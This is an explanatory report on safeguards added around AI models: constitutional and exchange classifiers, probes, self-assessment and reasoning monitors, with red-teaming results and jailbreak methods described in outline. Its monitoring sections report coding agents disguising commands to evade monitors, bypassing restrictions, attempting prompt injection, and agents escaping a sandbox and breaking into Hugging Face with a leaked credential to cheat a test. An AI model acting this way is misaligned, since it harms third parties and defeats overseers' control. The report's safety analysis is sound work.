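# AI safeguards added outside model training: how they reached frontier deployment and what that implies for alignment research

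## What is a safeguard outside the training pipeline?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can guard against a model's harmful behaviour by building protections into the model or adding them around it. They build protections in by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Protections added around the model are called external safeguards, and they leave the model itself unchanged. For example, a developer can install a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, or require a person's approval before the model takes certain actions. External safeguards come from different research than built-in protections, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how developers build and run a model.

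### How developers make and serve a model

A modern language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing nodes connected in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in stages. After collecting and cleaning data, they pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

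Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical images or well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the training system rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward may depend on what people prefer or, for mathematics and code, on whether the answer is correct. All of these steps work by changing the weights, and together they make up the training pipeline.

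Once the developer deploys a version of the model, its weights stay fixed until the next round of training. Running the model is called inference. The model takes in the user's text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through its layers and produces an answer one token at a time. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Many current models also write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

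Users rarely interact with a model alone. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gives examples of system components: a small model that scans the inputs to a bigger one, limits on free accounts, and the "system prompt", an instruction that tells the model how to behave on a given day.

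### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a user asks a chat service about a dangerous virus. The first check can be on the user's account, before any software analyzes the question. Developers can reserve some capabilities for verified users or restrict what a new account may do.

The question then goes to an input classifier, a model that scores text for a property such as harmfulness. If the score is high, the system can block the question. To save computing power, developers can arrange classifiers in a cascade, where a lightweight check screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more computing power. In tests by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, the best lightweight first stages cut computing use more than tenfold without significantly reducing the cascade's performance.

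If the question gets through, the system adds its standing instructions and passes everything to the protected model. While the model computes, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text) can look for internal patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. A monitor can read the chain of thought, if there is one. An output classifier can score the answer as it is generated and stop it partway. If the model is an agent, pursuing a goal with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, the developer can also step in after the model decides to act and before the action happens. Developers usually do this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to anything outside it, and by requiring a person to approve each execution of code.

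Most of these checkpoints appear in the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes measures that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, use or are studying. Developers decide separately how to respond to an alarm. According to the report, the common responses are to block or modify the answer, end the session, flag the content for a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact law enforcement. A system could also pass the question to a weaker model, which would still reply but would know less that is dangerous. The service can also keep a log for later review, whether or not a check has raised an alarm.

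### The test

All of these checkpoints are external safeguards, meaning that the developer could add, change or remove them without retraining the model they protect.

The Frontier Model Forum's own categories fall on either side of this line. Its "capability limitation" measures, such as filtering the training data, alter the weights or the training process. So do its "behavioral alignment" measures, which train the model to respond well. Both are training-side techniques. Detection and intervention, and access control, work on the use of the model and are external. (A fifth category, help for governments and other outside defenders, concerns neither the model nor the system around it.)

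An output filter clearly passes the test, because the model writes the same text whether the filter is on or off. Refusal training clearly fails. The developer shows the model examples of declined requests, or rewards it for declining, which changes the model's weights, so removing the tendency to refuse takes more training. That may be very little training, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Refusal training still fails because the test is whether changing a safeguard requires training, regardless of how much effort that takes.

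It also concerns only the protected model. Many classifiers are themselves trained models, and improving one takes a separate training run. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with classifiers around it, the company expected people to find new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past safeguards. It planned to generate synthetic jailbreaks resembling each discovery and train a new classifier on them, without having to change Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the new protections if the model turned out not to need them.

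Activation probes are harder to classify because they read the protected model's internal activations. Their main attraction is that they need little computation. In the experiments in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes did about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation, since they reuse activations the protected model already produces. A probe still counts as a safeguard outside the training pipeline because attaching it doesn't change the model's weights. However, the probe depends on the model, so developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version, although this can be quick. *GAVEL* (2026) reduces this dependence slightly. Its detectors identify small elements of what a model is doing, and its safety rules are logical combinations of those elements, so a developer can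 rewrite a rule without retraining the model or the detectors.

A developer can also have a model check its own conversation by giving the transcript to a second instance of the same model and asking whether it contains anything harmful. This technically passes the test for an external safeguard, because the developer can remove the second step at any time. But it is less separate than a filter built from another model, because the two instances have the same weights and may well have the same blind spots. If the developer then trains the model to be a better judge, that part of the safeguard is now inside the training pipeline.

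The most awkward case is a monitor around a training run, such as the one OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Activation classifiers check every token the model produces, including during reinforcement learning with tools, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing power being monitored. It has since added a central off switch called Control Room. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the switch cuts off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

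Such a monitor sits inside the training infrastructure, but it passes the test as long as it only watches and stops, because OpenAI could remove it without changing the data, the reward or the procedure. It no longer passes once its findings feed into the reward, because the model then learns from them and may learn to appear safe to the monitor. The same OpenAI post announces better reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, which is clearly a training-side technique. The boundary is less clear if staff pause a run and then decide to alter the reward, since the monitor has indirectly helped to shape the final weights.

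### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a user tries to cause with the model. Misalignment is the model itself acting against the intentions of its developer or user. External safeguards can address both, but a given safeguard is often designed for only one.

The protections that Anthropic put around Claude Opus 4 target a narrow part of misuse, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially extended help through many steps of the work. They focus mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful queries in a domain. Anthropic states that the protections are not intended to address anything unrelated to such weapons.

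OpenAI's monitoring of training runs addresses a different concern, the conduct of AI agents themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company expanded this monitoring after agents in controlled research environments bypassed security restrictions and accessed systems without authorisation.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same detection methods can apply to both problems, but evidence that a method works on one carries over much less well to the other. If testers spend thousands of hours trying to trick a classifier through a chat window, we learn a good deal about how it holds up against people, but little about how a monitor would hold up against a capable model that writes the reasoning the monitor relies on. Such a model may have learned to make this reasoning look harmless.

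### Blocking now and reviewing later

Safeguards also differ in when they act. One that blocks in real time has to be fast because it can delay answers, and its false alarms affect ordinary customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers required 23% more computation and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, and it treats both figures as limits on how practical the system was to deploy.

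Reviewing logs afterwards allows more time, so a slower and stronger model, or a person, can read a whole conversation. Reviewers can notice a user who has split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts, which a check on single messages tends to miss. But the user has already received the answer by then, so the company can only close the account and repair the classifier. Many users would also prefer, for privacy reasons, that the company not keep their conversations, and human reviewers can read only a limited number of them.

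How quickly a safeguard must detect harm depends on the task. An alert that arrives after 30 minutes is too late to stop a single harmful answer in a chat, but it may be early enough to stop an agent that needs a day to work its way through a computer network. A measure of how well a safeguard detects harm therefore means little unless the delay is also reported.

### Four families and a question about research

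Four families of external safeguard matter most in this report. Input and output classifiers score what users send and what the model returns, so that the system can allow, block or escalate it. Developers train constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed and what is restricted. Chain-of-thought monitors check the model's reasoning, usually together with its actions, for signs of misbehaviour. In AI control, developers plan for safety and set the rules for the model's work on the assumption that the model itself may be misaligned. These families overlap, since constitutional classifiers are a type of input and output classifier and AI control relies heavily on monitors.

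Developers can combine safeguards outside the training pipeline with better training when they deploy a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Second Key Update, 2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) supports doing the same during research, explaining that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so depends heavily on sandboxing and security while it tests its models.

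In research, however, the choice is real, because research agendas (programmes of related work) compete for people, money and computing power. A new external safeguard can in principle be added to an existing model, while a new training method has to wait until somebody trains a model with it. If external safeguards do in practice reach frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) sooner than changes to training do, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, have a reason to work on them when dangerous models may arrive soon. That reason is weaker if companies would have built the safeguard anyway, or if it works against careless users but fails against a misaligned model.

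## How do classifiers screen what goes into and comes out of a model?

Anthropic has published the design, computing overhead and test results of two generations of its constitutional classifiers, so outsiders can see in some detail how a filter around a model works. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). In preliminary experiments, they had fine-tuned a model to resist jailbreaks that had worked on it. The resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, so they turned to classifiers.

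The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert using a model to make a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to that person. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of the first ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably overstates the protection classifiers provide, since a jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next.

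### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted topics include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The restricted topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted list was essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

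The researchers then used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, to turn the rules into training examples. It wrote questions for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks, including some that took several turns of conversation. Finally, they added harmless questions from outside contractors.

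Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can respond to a new kind of misuse by editing the rules and generating a new dataset, without waiting for enough real cases to appear.

The classifiers are language models that the researchers fine-tuned on this data. A developer could instead instruct a general-purpose model to look for harmful content. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of that approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all three let more jailbreaks through, refused more ordinary traffic and used more computing power than a smaller fine-tuned model.

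### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier, the simpler of the two, reads the user's whole prompt inside a template that describes the task, and its next-token prediction is the verdict. The researchers also trained it to block prompts that set up a private code with the model, because a filter that had not read the prompt might be unable to decode the answer.

Screening the output is harder because users expect an answer to appear as the model writes it. The output classifier therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

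In training, each example has a label $y$, which is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a text of $T$ tokens, $t_{1:T}$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum runs over every opening portion of the text, from the first token alone to the whole text. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, gives a penalty that grows quickly as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If the text is harmful, an estimated probability of harm of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps training the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction, which helps prevent it from fitting the training examples too closely.

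A streaming filter can't take back a decision to stop. To reflect this, the researchers gradually changed the estimate they used in training from the probability at the current token to the highest probability at any token so far, completing the change by three-quarters of the way through. One false alarm early in a harmless answer would then count against everything after it. Training on the maximum alone was unstable because only the highest-scoring token then influences the weights, so they introduced the change slowly.

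This kind of filter also depends on the software that acts on its results. During testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had raised an alarm, which made it look as if one attacker had a universal jailbreak.

### The prototype and 3,000 hours of attacks

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, an exercise called red-teaming. It ran the two-month programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half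 the average for the unguarded model's answers.

None of the 113 submitted reports contained all ten answers at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no participant had more than six answers across all their reports. Anthropic usually says this effort took 3,000 hours, which is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

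However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses that much will stop many attacks just by blocking so many questions, so we can't infer from this test how well a filter acceptable to customers would resist attacks. Participants also earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to look for a better one.

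The researchers compared the classifiers with refusal training on a sample of the attackers' prompts and found that most of the protection came from the classifiers. A model with neither safeguard gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training alone reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filter, so even an unguarded model's reply contained little of what the grader checked for.

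### A version that customers could use

Anthropic needed a more practical version. According to its report on the safeguards, its ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires protection against persistent attempts to misuse a model for such weapons. Sharma and colleagues permitted more topics, reset the thresholds, widened the range of training examples and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They then tested them with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using rules about chemical weapons only.

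According to Anthropic, 86% of the test's 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. The 86% doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed in general, because the researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and some of the remaining prompts combined the most effective techniques they knew. Sharma and colleagues evaluated the classifiers on a separate set of 5,681 attempts that used techniques and disguises absent from the training examples.

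This version needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic found that it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable among questions about chemistry, where a filter for chemical weapons would be expected to make mistakes. It was also larger with broader rules. Under the constitution from the HackerOne programme, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

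### The public challenge

In February 2025, after the HackerOne programme ended, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

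Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. The successful methods mostly disguised the dangerous content or the purpose of the request.

Participants had some help that a real attacker would lack. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could only find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. But the participants had a few days and a $20,000 prize, while a government or a well-funded group could spend much more time and money.

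### Reading the question and the answer together

In further testing, Anthropic found two general ways around the first generation of classifiers. Some attacks scattered a harmful request across harmless material, while others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. Both exploited the fact that one classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the reply.

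These disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two such attacks it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. The gap between the two worried the researchers, because an attacker who kept looking might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

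*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model produces them, using the whole conversation as context each time. The researchers didn't need a new training method because their existing input classifiers also worked well on complete exchanges. However, a larger model now had to read all of the output, and the safeguard used 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

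To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers took 27 hours on average to find them. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

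These counts are so small that the difference could easily be chance: at the older design's rate, one would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the newer design had two. The designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. Still, there is good reason to expect an improvement, because a disguise that depends on the question is harder to maintain against a filter that has read the question.

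### What a cascade costs

To reduce the computing power that exchange classifiers use, Anthropic's researchers arranged two in a cascade. A smaller classifier screens each exchange and passes the ones it flags to a larger classifier, and only the larger one can refuse an exchange. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but does not affect the customer, so the first stage can be fairly crude as long as it misses very few harmful exchanges. The second stage cannot catch what the first one misses, so Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the great majority of harmful examples from its own tests.

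The average cost of checking one exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Take the cost of running the larger classifier once as the unit, so that $c_2 = 1$. In Anthropic's first cascade, the smaller classifier cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was then 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what it would cost to run the larger classifier on everything.

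The whole system used 5.4 times less computing power than the original exchange classifier, but the cascade accounted for only part of that reduction. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut computing power by a factor of three on its own. This leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

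The first stage, which screened everything, used about 77% of the compute (0.33 out of 0.43 units), so any large further saving had to come from reducing the compute used in that stage.

### A probe on the model's own activations

In 2025 Anthropic had already tried reusing the protected model's activations in the first stage of a cascade. The 2026 system does it with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results. At token $t$ the probability of harm is

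$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $W$ contains the learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A score $z_t$ of zero gives a probability of one half, and negative scores give lower probabilities. The best version used activations from every layer of the model, and performance fell with fewer layers.

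A probe needs very little computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on all layers of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

A single token can have a high score for no good reason. The researchers therefore trained the probe on a moving average of the last $M$ scores:

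$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −4. On its own, the last token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all sixteen scores is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%, so the answer continues. The running system instead uses an exponential moving average, in which older scores gradually lose influence. This has a similar effect and requires storing only one number between tokens.

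The other change concerns the training labels, which describe a complete exchange and not its separate parts. Consider two conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph. One goes on to ask for help with a weapon and the other doesn't. Ordinary training asks the probe to predict "harmful" throughout the first and "harmless" throughout the second, and the best it can do on the shared paragraph is to settle on 50%, although there is nothing harmful in it. The researchers avoided this by giving the tokens different weights in the loss:

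$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With $\tau = 1$, the value Anthropic used, a token with an average score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of a token with a score of −3. Giving the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score therefore adds almost no penalty, provided that the probe gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm can end the answer. In the researchers' tests, this loss worked better for probes than the scheme from the 2025 output classifier.

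In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was kept out of the training data, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the larger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers. Two text classifiers tended to rank the same attacks as most dangerous, while the probe's rankings matched theirs less closely. A weighted average of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores therefore let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same data they used to measure the result, so the figures are slightly too favourable, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

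In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system decides using a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units. This is about one-eighth of the first cascade's 0.43 units, which matches the reduction the researchers report. Anthropic estimates that the new safeguard would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

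### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the following figures for the four designs. The first row is Anthropic's own rebuilding of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries (number found) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 (13) | 0.073% |
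| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 (2) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 (5) | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.00505 (1) | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute, and the arithmetic above accounts for most of the saving. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. In 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and none that made the system answer all eight questions. But at the older design's rate, they would have found only about four high-risk vulnerabilities. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs taken together, in which attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the scale of rewards before testing the last two systems, so the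 comparison isn't entirely like for like. Outside the paid programme, expert attackers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade.

The two refusal figures for the older design measure different things. Sharma and colleagues reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points when they added classifiers for chemical weapons, in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The table's 0.073% is the share of traffic that the rebuilt system refused in its first week of production, with rules covering all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic also set the thresholds differently. In 2025 the researchers accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 5% on single questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while for the rebuilt system they aimed for 0.1%.

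The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results.

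The 0.05% figure isn't typical of Anthropic's current models either. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has broader filters that cover cybersecurity, biology and the development of frontier models. When they fire, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters, although it no longer did a short time later. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the rate at something like 5% of ordinary queries. That is one commentator's rough estimate, but it is a hundred times the figure in the table, and it suggests that the refusal rate depends at least as much on how cautious the developer chooses to be as on the classifier's design.

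### Asking the model afterwards

In October 2026 Anthropic described another check, called self-assessment, which uses the protected model as the classifier. After the model replies, it receives a hidden instruction to judge the whole conversation, including its reply. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the resulting note can give the reason for concern, the type of harm, a priority level and whether the model refused. The user doesn't see the note. The check has been running since June on a large part of Anthropic's traffic.

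The check adds little work because the model has already processed the conversation. It typically takes about ten additional tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. In August alone, the check identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual exploitation connected with a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

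Self-assessment only flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic still uses its other classifiers to block harmful answers in real time. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment identified 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another, more expensive classifier. A harmful conversation that both systems overlook doesn't count as a miss, so self-assessment could catch well below 78% of all harmful conversations. It could also catch some that the other classifier misses, which the test would count as false positives.

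Anthropic would not want to use self-assessment to block answers because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 13 of every 14 flags would be mistaken. Reviewers can cope with this if a stronger model sorts the flags first, but customers would find it much harder to accept if every flag blocked an answer.

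Anthropic also tested whether the method could recognise new kinds of harm by removing some examples of fraud and cyberattack from the training data. The model still detected 90% of such cases, Prothom Alo reports, which is encouraging for a system meant to notice new forms of misuse. The use of training data also implies that Anthropic trains the model for this task, so at least part of self-assessment belongs to the training pipeline.

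## How do monitors watch a model's reasoning and actions?

Monitors are programs, usually language models themselves, that read the record of an AI agent's work and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Developers run them because an agent may do something harmful along the way that it never mentions in its final answer. A filter on a chat service has to judge a short text very quickly, whereas an agent also opens files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, sometimes for hours before anyone looks at the result.

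### What a monitor receives and returns

Researchers call the record of an agent's work on one task a trajectory. It starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, followed by the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs) and those programs' responses. The last three repeat until the agent gives its final answer.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing program, but the agent lacks permission to open a folder it needs. It finds a colleague's password in an old file, logs in with it, makes the repair and replies that the program now works. The reply is true, and the tool calls show only a login and some edits, which could be legitimate. But if the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the password was probably not meant for it, a monitor that reads the reasoning has much stronger evidence. The monitor might then return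 a category, such as unauthorised access, and a severity level. Minor cases can go into a database for researchers, while serious ones go to a person who can stop the agent.

OpenAI tests how easy a model is to monitor by varying how much the monitor can see. One version sees the inputs and the chain of thought, another sees the inputs, outputs and tool calls but not the reasoning, and a third sees everything, according to an OpenAI description quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI uses the third to watch GPT-6 Astra, the model it began releasing in September 2026. The same post argues that a model must act to do most kinds of serious damage, so a monitor that sees only actions would still catch most of it. This is convincing for an agent that deletes a database, but less so for one that deliberately writes slightly faulty code, because the action looks like an honest mistake. Reading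 the reasoning helps in that case only if the reasoning is still informative, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in how informative Astra's reasoning is.

Some monitors check an action before the agent takes it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reads any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. According to OpenAI, the second model blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the review.

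### Watching OpenAI's own coding agents

Much of the public detail about agent monitoring comes from OpenAI, which at first focused on the coding agents its own employees used. By March 2026 it was monitoring 99.9% of this traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The system had covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

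If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor checked about 200,000 trajectories a day. People could look at only a tiny fraction of those, so they almost certainly never saw what the monitor missed.

OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. It had found no sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to being too eager to finish a user's task and treating restrictions as obstacles. It had seen no sign of further motives, such as self-preservation.

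Some agents also attempted prompt injection, writing text designed to make its reader follow instructions it shouldn't. After an automated loop had asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began telling the "user" to delete its security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt, but someone else could read the transcript as a deliberate effort to make the questions stop. A monitor has to assign a category and a severity to such cases, and a reviewer may reasonably disagree with both.

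The monitor found no sabotage, but this is only modest evidence that there was none. It flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and more, but employees report only what they notice. Both could miss sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug. Also, if a company uses its latest model to monitor that same model, a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI ran several different monitors over each trajectory, including older models, which makes such collusion harder but doesn't rule it out.

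### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents could also do damage outside internal coding. In July 2026 the company was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed.

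On 8 July agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They searched outside services for solutions to their test tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

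The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Their reasoning was often candid. One agent considered using a leaked credential against Hugging Face and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", before returning to its goal of finding a solution. A monitor that reads chains of thought could have detected a remark like that. OpenAI had such monitors on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

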